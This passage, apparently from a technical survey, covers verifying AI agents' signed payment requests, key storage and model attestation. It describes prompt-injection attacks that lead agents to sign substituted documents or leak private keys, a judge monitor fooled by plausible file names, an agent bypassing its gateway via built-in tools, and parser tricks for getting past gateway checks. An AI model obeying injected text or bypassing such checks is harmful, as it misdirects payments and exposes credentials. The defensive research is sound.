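 "amount":"480.00","currency":"EUR","amount":"48000.00"}
```

The signature, digest and nonce are all correct. In step 11 the gateway's parser keeps the first amount, 480, which the gateway finds is within the limit. The payment service's parser keeps the last amount, so the service pays 48,000 euros.

The gateway could prevent this by rewriting the JSON from its parsed copy, so that the backend receives only the amount the gateway checked. The digest would change, but the gateway's new signature could cover the new digest. It's simpler to reject any body that repeats a name, since a legitimate runtime doesn't need to send one. It's safer still if the payment service also checks the amount it is about to pay against the limit.

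The same thing can happen with paths. If the agent may use anything under `/payments` and signs a request for `/payments/../refunds`, a gateway that checks only the beginning of the path will allow it. If the backend then resolves the `..`, it runs `/refunds`. The gateway should refuse paths that contain `..` segments, including encoded ones.

The gateway and the backend can even differ on where a request ends. The backend may then treat the last part of a body as a second request that the gateway never checked. A backend that requires the gateway's signature on every request would reject this second request because the gateway never signed it.

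### Refusing a request without helping an attacker

Detailed error messages can help an attacker who has found stolen material. Suppose the attacker has an agent's old certificate but not its key, and sends the certificate with a made-up signature. If the gateway returns "certificate revoked", the attacker knows to give up. If it returns "invalid signature", the attacker learns that the certificate is still good and the key is worth looking for.

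Salowey and Sheffer therefore require the same response, 400 Bad Request, whether the token or the signature failed. They advise against the more familiar 401 because HTTP requires a 401 response to offer a standard login method, which doesn't fit their scheme. The gateway's response time can still reveal something about the failure, particularly if only some failures involve a slow query to an issuer.

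Uniform errors make debugging harder for honest developers. To help them, the gateway can put a random reference number in the response and log the failed step under that number for its operator to look up. After step 10, the gateway has verified that the sender holds the key and that the request is new, so it can return a more specific error, such as 403 Forbidden with a message that the agent isn't allowed to make this payment.

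Sometimes the gateway can't complete a check. Meunier and Major recommend that verifiers distinguish between three outcomes: verified, invalid, and unverified, where "unverified" means the verifier couldn't get enough information to decide. A news site might treat an unverified request like any other anonymous visit, but a payment gateway should refuse it. Otherwise an attacker could avoid the check by making it impossible to complete, for example by naming a key directory that never responds.

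Such failures tend to happen together, so refusing can block many payments at once. If buyer.example's directory is down when a gateway's stored copy expires, and the gateway has no other usable copy of the key, it refuses every payment from that company, including legitimate ones.

With Web Bot Auth, the gateway fetches the key from a location given in a request it hasn't yet verified, so it should refuse to connect to private addresses. It has to check the IP address it actually connects to, not just the domain name, because an attacker can point a public domain name at a private address.

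Meunier and Major also forbid the gateway from automatically following redirects when it fetches keys, since a harmless-looking site could redirect it to an internal machine. They recommend limiting the number of keys in a directory. If many requests name the same directory at once, the gateway should fetch it once and use the result for all of them, which also makes it harder for an attacker to flood someone else's website through the gateway. The gateway can cache a failed fetch for up to five minutes to avoid repeated attempts, but it mustn't treat that failure as proof that a signature is invalid.

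A payment gateway can avoid most of this trouble by fetching keys only for companies on its approved list, on its own schedule. If a request names any other address, the gateway rejects it without fetching anything.

### Testing whether the gateway still checks

A programmer may switch verification off while debugging and forget to switch it back on. Nothing appears to be wrong, because a signed request is an ordinary HTTP request with extra headers, and every genuine payment still goes through. Backman and colleagues point out that tests with valid signatures can't detect this, and recommend testing with invalid ones too.

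The operator can start with the six bad requests in the table, sending them after every software update and at intervals in production, and raise an alarm if the gateway forwards any of them. Each should be wrong in only one respect. If the request with an altered amount also has an old timestamp, the gateway will refuse it at step 6, and step 9 will go untested. The operator should also send the good request, because a gateway that refuses everything would pass the other six tests. Using a dedicated test account prevents the tests from moving real money.

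Another useful test is to send a request signed with one of the example keys in RFC 9421. The RFC includes the private keys, so anyone can sign with them. Meunier and Major forbid using these keys in production and advise verifiers to reject them.

The gateway has to check the key's dates separately, because HTTP_VERIFY doesn't check them. A test can easily miss this check, as SeatGeek's demonstration code shows. The code contains a real signature from ChatGPT agent, created on 11 August 2025, and a public key whose listed expiry date is 8 August.

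### What SeatGeek found at its own gateway

SeatGeek first wanted to verify signatures on the servers of Fastly, its content delivery provider, so that forged requests would never reach its own machines. Fastly's configuration language didn't support Ed25519, the algorithm ChatGPT agent uses, so SeatGeek put the check in its Kong gateway instead.

SeatGeek's engineers had most of their difficulties in rebuilding the signature base. They had to put component names in quotation marks, leave the query out of the path, avoid adding a second pair of quotation marks around the agent's address, and read the order of the components from the request instead of assuming it. Any mistake here makes the gateway reject genuine requests. They found the errors by feeding real requests into Cloudflare's open-source library and comparing its signature base with their own.

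The check adds 600 to 900 microseconds to each request from ChatGPT agent, about 3% of the gateway's average latency. SeatGeek cites benchmarks of about 70,000 Ed25519 verifications a second on one processor core, or 14 microseconds each, so most of the added time probably goes to other work, such as parsing headers and building the signed string. SeatGeek estimates that one gateway instance can verify about 20,000 signatures a second.

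Some of SeatGeek's choices suit ticket searches better than payments. SeatGeek verifies a request only if it carries both a Signature and a Signature-Agent header, so ordinary customers notice nothing. Anyone can remove those headers and be treated as an unsigned visitor, which is fine on a public website, but a payment gateway has to refuse unsigned requests. SeatGeek's sample signature is valid for an hour and doesn't cover the query, which holds the search terms and location. SeatGeek relies on timestamps to prevent replay, but timestamps alone would let a copied request through for the rest of that hour.

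SeatGeek kept its firewall rules, rate limits and checks for unusual behaviour, because a compromised agent could still send harmful requests with valid signatures.

### Verification across large networks

Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) describes a shorter procedure than the one for payments. Cloudflare's servers look for the three signature headers, check that they already have the key, check the expiry time and the tag, then build the signature base and verify the signature against it. Cloudflare uses only keys that an operator has registered, so a stranger's request can't make it fetch an unknown address. If a step fails, Cloudflare falls back on its older ways of recognising bots. It calls this a "soft downgrade" and says it wants to limit these downgrades as the system matures.

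The procedure has no nonce check. Rijo reports that Cloudflare advises short signature lifetimes because it doesn't check whether a nonce has been used before. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation says that a minute is often enough. A payment service behind Cloudflare would need its own replay cache.

Other large providers differ mainly in what they do after a signature passes. AWS (2025) announced that its web firewall automatically allows verified agents. Akamai verifies the signature, then lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the request. Akamai's design is closer to the twelve steps, which treat identity and permission separately.

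Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer first and verify the signature later, before it expires. If the signature is invalid, the site can penalise the sender's later requests. This could be useful for a public page if the site would otherwise have to wait for a key directory. It makes no sense for a payment, because the money would already have been sent before the check, and SeatGeek's figures suggest that the site would save less than a millisecond if it had already stored the key.

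Verification can also fail when the agent and the gateway follow different versions of the draft. Google sends its agent's address with a label, as `g="https://agent.bot.goog"`, which is the form Meunier and Major now require. According to Cloudflare's documentation, verification fails if a request uses this form, and operators should send the address without a label. If both companies' documentation is up to date, Cloudflare can't verify Google's signed requests.

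There is little evidence on how many agents sign their requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found only one that did, ChatGPT agent. Six of the 30 explicitly used browser-like identification and residential or local network addresses, which makes their traffic look like a person's. By September 2026, Rijo also listed Google's agent and the browser service in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore as signers.

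Many more websites could now check signatures than there are agents that send them. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network. That figure measures how many sites the check could protect, not how many requests are signed. Cloudflare's original proposal warned that signatures might add notable overhead at internet scale, and the company promised to report on it as adoption grew. SeatGeek's measurements suggest that the overhead per request is small, but they come from one company's gateway and one agent's traffic.

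## What a valid signature proves and what it leaves open

When the gateway forwards the 480-euro payment, the payment service may conclude that the customer's approved agent meant to pay Lindgren Paper and had permission to do so. That conclusion depends on seven premises, and the gateway's checks support only some of them.

1. **Nobody can forge a signature.** The gateway supports this by accepting only algorithms on its own list. It assumes that the mathematics holds and that the cryptographic code has no serious bugs.
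2. **Only the accounts agent can use the key.** This is mostly an assumption. Certificate dates and revocation limit how long a stolen key works, but they can't show that nobody has copied it.
3. **The issuer gave the key the right name.** The gateway checks that it trusts the issuer and that the issuer may name agents at buyer.example. It assumes that the issuer found out who was asking before it signed the certificate.
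4. **The runtime signed what the model proposed.** This is an assumption. The gateway receives the request but never the model's output, so it can't compare them.
5. **The model was the approved one.** This is also an assumption, because the certificate in the example names an agent and doesn't describe a model.
6. **The proposal followed the principal's wishes.** The principal is the person or company the agent acts for. The gateway assumes this too, because it has no record of what the company asked the agent to do.
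7. **The agent had permission.** The gateway checks this in step 11, against rules that somebody wrote. It assumes that the rules are correct and up to date.

The last two premises are independent. A manager may want the agent to pay 5,000 euros when its limit is 1,000, and the agent may pay a bill within its limit that nobody wanted it to pay.

A short calculation shows why the signature helps with some premises and not with others. Take two explanations of a payment, A and B. A valid signature changes the odds between them like this:

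```
odds after  =  odds before  x  P(valid signature | A)
                               ----------------------
                               P(valid signature | B)
```

An outsider without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid signature, so a valid signature practically rules out that an outsider sent the request. It doesn't help distinguish a request the approved model proposed from one a clerk typed into the runtime. The runtime is almost certain to produce a valid signature in both cases, so the odds between them don't change. If one payment in 1,000 from this runtime was typed by hand, the same is true of the payments that pass verification, even with a stronger signature algorithm.

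### Five payments with valid signatures

Each of the following payments could pass all twelve of the gateway's steps.

If a thief copies the agent's private key and signs a payment on another machine, premise 2 is false, but the gateway can't detect that until someone reports the theft or the certificate expires.

**A person may have typed the request.** A clerk adds a payment to the runtime's queue by hand, and the runtime gets it signed as usual. The key is where it belongs, and the clerk may have the right to pay the invoice. But premise 4 is false, and the payment is logged as the accounts agent's. The clerk can blame the model if the payment turns out to be fraudulent, and the company could also blame a clerk for a mistake the model made.

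*Witnessd* (Condrey, 2026) addresses the reverse problem, in which an author signs text that a model wrote. Its system records that somebody typed the text by delaying keystrokes by 0.5 to 3 milliseconds, an amount calculated from a secret and the current state of the document. In Condrey's tests, all 1,000 genuine records verified and all 30,000 forgeries failed. Condrey acknowledges that a person who copies out a model's text by hand still produces a genuine record. The method also can't show that a payment came from a model, because a clerk could make the payment with the recording off.

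Suppose an engineer switches the runtime to a cheaper model during an outage and forgets to switch it back. The runtime and the key haven't changed, so every signature is still valid even though premise 5 is now false.

The company may have tested the approved model thoroughly, but those tests say little about how its replacement will behave. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) ran eight attack scenarios on 15 models, five times each, and counted a refusal only if the model never attempted the dangerous action. Among the models that completed all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused half.

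**An approved model can be misled by text it reads.** In a prompt injection attack, someone might send the company an invoice containing text that leads the model to pay the wrong company. The key is safe, the name is right, the model is the approved one, and the runtime signs exactly what the model proposed. Only premise 6 is false, so better evidence for the first five wouldn't stop the payment.

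**An approved model can make a mistake on its own.** The invoice gives the amount as "480,00", with a decimal comma, and the model writes 48000.00. There is no attacker to detect. A limit of 1,000 euros would stop this payment at step 11, but if the model had swapped two digits and written 840.00, the payment would have gone through.

After a bad payment, the company needs to know which of these happened, because each calls for a different response. For example, replacing the key helps if it was stolen but not if the model was misled. The signed request can look the same in all five cases, so the company needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as which model was running or where a particular output came from.

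### Who can make the key sign

A forgery here means a signature on a message that the key was never used to sign. Unforgeability therefore doesn't rule out misuse of the key, such as getting the accounts agent to sign a false payment.

Several groups can cause the accounts agent's key to sign something:

- anyone who can add to the runtime's queue or change its settings
- any program that the signing service mistakes for the runtime
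- anyone who can install an update to the runtime
- the machine's administrators
- suppliers and others whose text the model reads

People in the last group have the least control, because they can only influence what the model proposes. But they are the largest group, since anyone who knows the company's email address can send it an invoice.

Where the company keeps the key affects who can copy it much more than who can make it sign:

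| Where the key is | Who can copy it | Who can make it sign |
|---|---|---|
| In a file or setting that the model's tools can read | Anyone who can get the model to read it out, and other programs on the same account | Anyone with a copy, from any machine |
| In the runtime's memory | Anyone who can read that memory | Anyone who controls the runtime or what goes into it |
| In a separate signing process | An administrator, or someone who takes over the signing process | Any program that the signing process accepts as the runtime |
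| In a hardware module | Nobody, short of a physical attack or a flaw in the module | Any program with an open session, unless other software checks its requests |

The first arrangement is common and dangerous. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes how instructions in an email caused the agent framework OpenClaw to leak private keys in under five minutes. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting AI tools already installed there to search for them.

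A software vault helps protect the key until the runtime needs it. The vault then places the key in the runtime's memory, and anyone who can copy that memory gets the key.

A separate signing process keeps the key out of the runtime, so neither the model nor the programs it starts can read it. The signing process must then determine which programs to accept requests from, which is hard on an ordinary computer. Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems can't reliably prove which program requested a signature.

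### Why hardware prevents copying but not misuse

A hardware module generates the private key internally and never releases it. Other software gets only a handle, a number that refers to the key during one session. To sign data, the software sends it to the module, which returns a signature. Copying the machine's entire memory therefore doesn't reveal the key.

The module can't distinguish a good payment from a bad one. With ECDSA, it usually receives only a 32-byte hash, which doesn't reveal the payee or the amount. If the request comes through a valid session, the module signs it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that has legitimate authority and uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it.

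Storing the key in hardware still limits the damage. An attacker with a copied key can sign from anywhere until the key expires or the issuer revokes it. If the key is in hardware, the attacker has to sign through the agent's machine, so the operator can stop new signatures by disconnecting that machine. Requests the attacker has already signed for later use are still a risk, unless the gateway issues the nonces.

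Sambrook and Sovio, of Huawei's hardware security laboratory, gave three models tasks such as signing a contract and planted an attacker's instructions in what the models read. With the signing key behind a hardware interface and the other protections off, the models signed the wrong document in 18 of 108 trials. In another 36 trials, the key was in an ordinary file, and the models read it out in 8.

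The models also failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-72B signed a substituted document in 11 of 24 trials but never disclosed the key. DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed a substituted document in only 1 of 24 trials but disclosed the key in 6 of 12. These rates probably overstate how often the attacks would succeed in ordinary use, because the system prompt told the models to follow all instructions. A fourth model did what the attacker wanted in only 1 of 48 trials, and Sambrook and Sovio left it out of the totals.

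### Committing to an action in advance

Sambrook and Sovio put a control program in front of the hardware. When the operator already knows what the agent should sign, it works like this:

1. Before the agent reads anything, the operator registers the hash of the intended document. The agent can't call the tool that does this.
2. The agent does its work and asks for a signature.
3. The control program checks that the agent may use this tool and hasn't exceeded its quota. It hashes the document and refuses to continue if the hash differs from the registered one.
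4. A second language model, the judge, compares the user's original request with the action and can block it.
5. The hardware signs.

If the operator hasn't registered a hash, or the agent has fetched content from the web, a person must approve the signature before step 5.

With these protections on, none of the 144 attacks succeeded. The comparison in step 3 stopped the substituted documents, and the attacks on the key failed because there was no key file to read. The protections didn't block any of the 20 legitimate tasks that the models attempted. Most of these tests used software that imitates a hardware module. A real security chip passed the functional tests, but Sambrook and Sovio didn't repeat the attacks on it.

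The judge was much less reliable than the hash. In one experiment, Sambrook and Sovio made the judge the only protection while an attacker tried to replace the named contract with another file. The judge blocked the attack in all 60 trials where the other file had an unrelated name, but in none of the 60 where the name resembled the expected one. In those trials, the attack succeeded about as often as with no protection. The judge received the file's name and size but not its contents. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that the system's security should never depend on the judge, which mainly saves people from reviewing obvious attacks.

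Requiring human approval also stopped every attack in the tests, but nobody reviewed the requests. The attacks failed because the waiting time ran out, and in the tests of legitimate work a script approved everything. The results therefore show that the system waits for a person, but not how often a busy person would notice that something was wrong.

The accounts agent could use a similar commitment. Sambrook and Sovio suggest fixing the recipient and the amount before an agent reads an invoice. The buyer knows both when it orders the paper, so it could register "Lindgren Paper, 480.00 EUR" from the purchase order. The control program would then refuse a payment to another company or for 48,000 euros, whether the model had been misled or replaced, a clerk had typed the request, or a comma was misplaced. It would compare only the recipient and amount, because the agent writes the exact request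 later. An unexpected invoice has no purchase order, so a person would have to approve it.

Without the judge, the checks take about 10 milliseconds with the imitation module and 350 milliseconds with the real chip. The judge adds roughly a second and handles only about 0.8 requests per second. This is fast enough for paying invoices but too slow for an agent that signs every web request.

The checks also don't help if the agent can reach the key another way. Sambrook and Sovio recommend separate keys, warning that ordinary developer tools can send requests straight to the hardware. If the agent can run such a tool with the same key, it can get signatures without passing any of the checks.

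### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's design, published in November 2026, combines a separate signing process with secure hardware. It borrows from passkeys, the key pairs that phones and laptops use in place of passwords. A passkey works for only one website, and the browser supplies the site's address, so a user can't accidentally use it on a fake site. Ordinary passkeys don't suit an agent that works alone, because a person has to approve each use.

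In the Agent Authenticator, a background program sends signing requests to the hardware, and the model has no access to the keys. The runtime takes the service's address from the live TLS connection, so a misled model can request a payment but can't make a signature for a false site look like one for payments.example.

A person also signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, which of them need fresh approval, and when it expires. For the accounts agent, it could allow payments of up to 1,000 euros at payments.example until the end of December. The payment would then proceed as follows:

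1. The payment service sends a fresh challenge.
2. The authenticator checks the requested payment against the mandate.
3. If the payment needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone, and the person signs that exact payment.
4. The authenticator signs the service's address, the challenge, the action, a hash of the mandate and a counter. It also signs a flag that shows whether a person approved this particular action.
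5. The service checks everything and issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key.

The counter must rise with each request. If two copies of a key are in use, the service will eventually receive a number that isn't higher than the last, and it will revoke the key.

The service also learns how well the key is protected, on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, the key is kept in ordinary software. At level 2, it is kept in dedicated hardware, but the machine's other software is unprotected. Level 3 also isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime. A service could require level 2 and human approval for an important action.

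The design protects well against a stolen key and limits what a misled model can do. It protects less against a clerk who types into a genuine runtime's queue, because the authenticator would accept that runtime's request. The authenticator would also sign a mistaken payment of 840 euros, which is within the mandate.

Ganesan hasn't built a full implementation and reports no measurements. He judges that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two, and he calls these judgments qualitative. An administrator on the machine can defeat the check that identifies which program is making a request. People who receive too many approval requests may also stop reading them.

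The authenticator also keeps a signed record of every action it allows or refuses under a named person's mandate. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, and services receive the latest hash with each signature, so the operator can't secretly rewrite the record later. If a payment were disputed, the record would show who had authorized the agent and whether anyone had approved the payment itself, but not which model had proposed it.

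### Identity and permission

A service can have evidence of identity without evidence of permission, or the reverse. Flanagan points out that knowing which software sent a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it. She adds that a service can confirm an agent's authority without necessarily knowing who granted it.

Kodathala's aiAuthZ ties each of an agent's actions to the person who last gave it an instruction. It is a gateway between the agent's runtime and its tools, on a machine that the agent has no credentials for. Each user message carries an HMAC over the user's name, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time. To call a tool, the runtime must include the identifier of the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the permissions of the user who sent it. Text in a document saying that the owner has approved a payment doesn't change whose permissions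 apply.

In tests with 15 models, no attack got past this gateway. Kodathala notes that this follows directly from the rules, which denied the user access to the dangerous tools. A comparison on nine cases reconstructed from real agent failures is more informative. The full system blocked all nine, while rules based only on the action and its details blocked four. The other five involved impersonation, where the same action was acceptable from the owner but not from a stranger. Kodathala rebuilt the simpler designs for this comparison and didn't run the original systems.

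Knowing who the user is doesn't help when an attacker's text, such as a misleading invoice, triggers actions in that user's own session. In a banking test, the gateway blocked all seven actions that attackers had induced, which Kodathala attributes to a list of known payees, not to the user's identity. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. No attack had succeeded against either of the two models without the gateway, so in this test the list reduced task completion without preventing a successful attack.

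The gateway could have produced the HMAC too, which is a problem if someone later disputes a payment. The gateway's log can be enough evidence for the company that runs it, but not for a court or a customer who distrusts that company. Kodathala suggests private-key signatures for cases where this matters.

Like the hardware key, the checks only work if nothing can bypass them. When Kodathala left a runtime's built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway.

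**Proving permission without revealing everything.** The prototype in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private facts behind it. The agent proves three things together:

- It knows the secret behind its public identifier.
- Its plan has the hash that it has sent to the gateway.
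- The plan and the agent's private attributes satisfy a policy.

An agent could prove that a payment is within its spending limit without revealing the limit. If someone attached the proof to a different plan, the hash wouldn't match.

A signature alone doesn't prove that a request satisfies a policy. Creating a proof that it does took 352 milliseconds on average and verifying it took 309, including the time to start the program. The proof was 805 bytes long. SeatGeek's gateway needed less than a millisecond to check a signature.

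The proof is evidence for premise 7, but if the programmer encoded the wrong spending limit, the agent can produce a correct proof for a payment the company never meant to allow. Circumstances can also change after the check, for instance if the supplier cancels the invoice a second later. According to the prototype's paper, a committed request also doesn't reveal what the agent intended, and the runtime may carry out something other than the plan it proved.

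This last problem is smaller at the payment gateway, which forwards the same payment it checked, than when an agent proves one plan at the start of a long job and then acts on it for an hour.

Permission is harder to check when agents delegate. If the accounts agent passes a payment to a helper agent, the helper can sign correctly with its own key and still exceed what the company allowed. Each agent's permissions must be no wider than those of the agent before it:

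```
scope(k)  is a subset of  scope(k-1)
```

Ganesan's mandates require this. The zero-knowledge prototype covers only one agent and one gateway, and leaves chains of agents to later work.

### Identity or intent

Meunier and Major's first aim for signatures in Web Bot Auth is to let a site tell when it is dealing with the same party as before. The protocol is for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. It doesn't try to stop a dishonest operator from abandoning its address and starting again under a new one.

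Recognizing an operator can help hold it accountable, because an operator with a lasting name can lose the access that name has earned. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes a "Verified" bot or agent as one that declares itself honestly and doesn't abuse the trust it has earned. Flanagan thinks the best reason to identify agents may be to work out who is liable when something goes wrong. The threat of losing access works better on established companies than on unknown ones, because a new web address costs little and a good reputation takes time to rebuild.

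It's also not always clear who should be held responsible for a request. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* treats a bot as verified when its owner directs what it does. It puts services such as ChatGPT agent, whose users give the instructions, in a separate category called "signed agents".

If one user of a shared agent misbehaves, a site that sees only the shared signature may have to block all of the agent's users or none. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a "Hashed User ID" now lets sites act against a single account behind a shared agent. But a stable identifier can also help sites track the user.

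Critics think the emphasis on identity misses the harder problem of judging an agent's intent. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, warns that the web's new identity layer will show a site who is making a request but not whether to allow it. DataDome argues that a verified agent can still behave maliciously or go beyond its task, so sites need to monitor agents' intent continuously. DataDome sells such monitoring, but the misled accounts agent supports its argument, because that agent's identity is genuine. Even Akamai, which supports Web Bot Auth, describes it as verifying where a request came from, not as defining trust.

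The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since Meunier and Major explicitly leave decisions about permission and trust to each website. The harder problem is how a site could learn what an agent intends to do.

One way to establish an agent's intent is to ask the agent to declare it. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign a header that states its purpose. Akamai describes another scheme, Know Your Agent, which links an agent to a verified organisation or user and can also carry a stated intent. But the signature only proves that someone with the key made the statement. A misled accounts agent would still declare that it was paying a supplier's invoice, as it normally would.

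A site can also infer intent from behaviour, but the inference can fail. A plausible file name was enough to defeat Sambrook and Sovio's judge. Commercial systems may do better because they can observe many more signals over a longer period, but a single ordinary-looking payment provides little evidence of intent.

A payment service can check the payment itself instead of inferring the agent's intent. It can require a known payee, an amount within the limit and a matching purchase order, and these checks work whether the agent is honest, misled or mistaken. An ordinary website often can't list acceptable actions so precisely, so it relies more on judging the agent's behaviour. A verified name helps because it lets the site connect today's requests with what the same agent did last week.

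## Checking which model runs behind the key

Authentication shows only that the sender holds a certain key. If an engineer swaps the accounts agent's model for a cheaper one, the signing key and certificate stay the same, so the gateway can't detect the change. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on how organisations manage machine identities, points out that an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE credential while running a compromised model. Detecting a swapped model requires attestation, which is signed evidence about the software or model configuration that is running.

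Companies already use a limited kind of attestation when they issue workload credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that a SPIFFE issuer checks properties of the process that requests a credential, which "authenticates the container and not the content". *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to models. SPIFFE can show which machine or container is running, but not which weights, the numbers that a model learned in training. Someone could replace the weights file without changing the container.

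### From a measurement to a certificate

Attestation starts with a measurement, a hash of a piece of software taken before it runs. The runtime can't usefully measure itself, because a modified runtime could report the original's hash. Each layer of software therefore measures the next. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give the example of a machine whose read-only startup code measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system's kernel. The kernel could go on to measure the runtime, and the runtime could measure the model's files. The machine can combine the results into one value:

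```
m(0) = 0
m(i) = H( m(i-1) || H(component i) )
```

H is a hash function, and component i is the i-th piece of software or data to load. Each value depends on the one before, so a component can't remove its own entry once it has started. It can still record a false measurement for whatever it loads next, so after one bad component, none of the later measurements can be trusted.

Hardware has to protect the first layer and the result. A trusted execution environment is an area that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA as prominent examples. An accounts agent inside such an environment could get its certificate like this:

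1. The environment starts. The hardware and each layer of software measure what they load: the runtime, the weights and the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions.
2. The runtime generates a key pair inside the environment. The private key never leaves it.
3. The issuer sends a fresh random challenge.
4. The hardware signs the measurement, a hash of the public key and the challenge, using a key that the manufacturer has certified.
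5. The issuer checks the manufacturer's certificate and the hardware's signature, then compares the measurement with a list of approved values.
6. If everything matches, the issuer signs a one-hour certificate for the agent's public key.
7. The agent signs its payments, and the gateway runs its usual twelve steps.

The evidence from step 4 has this form:

```
E = Sign_HW( m || H(K_pub) || c )
```

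Here m is the measurement, K_pub is the agent's public key, and c is the challenge. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the same sequence of measuring, signing and comparing. Including the key's hash follows designs such as *πCreds* (2026), in which the environment creates its keys at startup and puts the public key's fingerprint in the evidence.

Without the key's hash, an attacker could copy genuine evidence from the agent's machine and attach their own public key. Without the challenge, a thief who had extracted one environment's private key could resend that environment's old evidence and renew the certificate long after it had shut down. If the issuer skipped the comparison in step 5, malicious software would pass, because the hardware signs a correct measurement of whatever is running.

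Birkholz and colleagues compare this arrangement to a passport. An authority examines the evidence once, and the holder shows the result to anyone who trusts that authority. They call the alternative a background check. The agent would send its evidence to the gateway, which would forward it to a separate verifier and wait for an answer. The gateway would then detect immediately that a software version was no longer approved, but payments would stop whenever the verifier was down. A one-hour certificate seems the better compromise for the payment service.

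With the passport arrangement, the gateway also doesn't have to interpret every manufacturer's evidence. Under Ganesan's assurance levels, it would need only a number, which would be 3 for the steps above, or 1 for a key in an operating system's keystore or an ordinary cloud workload identity.

### What the signature means after attestation

If the hardware and the issuer worked correctly, a valid payment signature shows that the key came from an environment that started with the approved runtime, weights and prompt. If an engineer starts the agent with a cheaper model, the measurement changes and the issuer refuses the certificate. A valid signature is therefore evidence that the agent is running the approved model, because it would be much less likely with a different one.

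This holds only if the approved runtime can't load another model while it still has the key. In *Proof-of-Guardrail*, for example, the environment measures a safety program at startup and loads the developer's agent afterwards, so the measurement doesn't cover the agent.

The clerk who types a payment into the queue is harder to stop, because if the approved runtime has a queue for manual payments, it will still sign them and its measurement will be correct. But an auditor can now read the runtime's source code, confirm that it builds to the approved hash, and check whether it has such a queue. The company could then approve only a version that signs nothing except the model's own proposals.

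A passed check also doesn't rule out a compromise after launch. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes it as evidence that the approved software was launched. An attacker who later exploits a bug in the runtime can use the key without changing any measurement. The approved list can go out of date too, because a version with a known flaw keeps passing until someone removes its hash.

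Attestation doesn't help against a misleading invoice, which can fool the approved model too.

### Names, weights and prompts

A company that wants to attest "the approved model" has to decide what to compare.

| What the issuer compares | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name in the runtime's settings | Someone selects a model with a different name | Different weights under the same name |
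| A hash of the weights | Any change to the weights, even to one number | A new prompt, new tools or new settings |
| A hash of the system prompt | Any edit to the standing instructions | Instructions hidden in an invoice |

Otsuka and colleagues identify a model by its weights and an agent by its prompt, tools and permissions. By this definition, two agents with the same weights run the same model, even if one pays invoices and the other writes advertisements. The accounts agent needs evidence of both identities, since a changed prompt can do as much harm as a changed model.

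A model hash in an identity document helps verify which model is running only if something compares it with the running model. Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier framework by Huang and colleagues, who also designed the Agent Name Service, for omitting this check. An attacker could swap the model and leave the document unchanged. Ramil and colleagues also propose monitoring the agent's behaviour over time and flagging a model that no longer performs as expected from its record. This needs no special hardware, but a single payment of 480 euros provides very little behaviour to assess.

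Exact hashes also have practical problems. If the company stores the same model at lower numerical precision to save memory, the hash changes, and somebody has to test and approve the new version. Small add-on files can change a model's behaviour without changing the main weights, so the runtime has to measure those files too. If the runtime inserts today's date into the system prompt, the hash changes every day, so it's better to hash the template and measure the code that fills it in.

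Hashing also takes time. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes. Hashing it at 2 gigabytes a second takes 70 seconds, which is acceptable at startup but not for every payment.

Not all published demonstrations have reached this stage. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) ran the procedure with a simulated security chip and a placeholder for the model's measurement. The paper gives using a real chip and a properly measured model as the next step.

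Even a perfect match doesn't determine what the agent will do. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input.

### The Agent Trust Infrastructure study

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured how much attestation adds to ordinary identity checks. They simulated eight organisations, each with five agents that handle student records, and ran the attacks on two of them. A checkpoint outside the agents' models applied up to four layers of checks:

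- Identity requires the sender to sign the request with its key.
- Trust checks the certificate's issuer, dates and revocation.
- Attestation compares the agent's model, its web search tool and its system prompt with the approved versions.
- Policy checks each database read and write that the agent attempts.

A fifth layer, accountability, keeps a signed log and blocks nothing.

Nguyen and Husain wrote 14 attacks in five wordings each and ran them on five models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With three repetitions, that makes 75 trials per attack. They started with no defence and added one layer at a time. A panel of five judge models decided by majority vote whether each attack had been stopped. These are the percentages stopped:

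| Attack | No defence | + Identity | + Trust | + Attestation | + Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a key | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent told to leak another office's data | 44 | 61 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| Staff member exports records in bulk | 96 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 81 |
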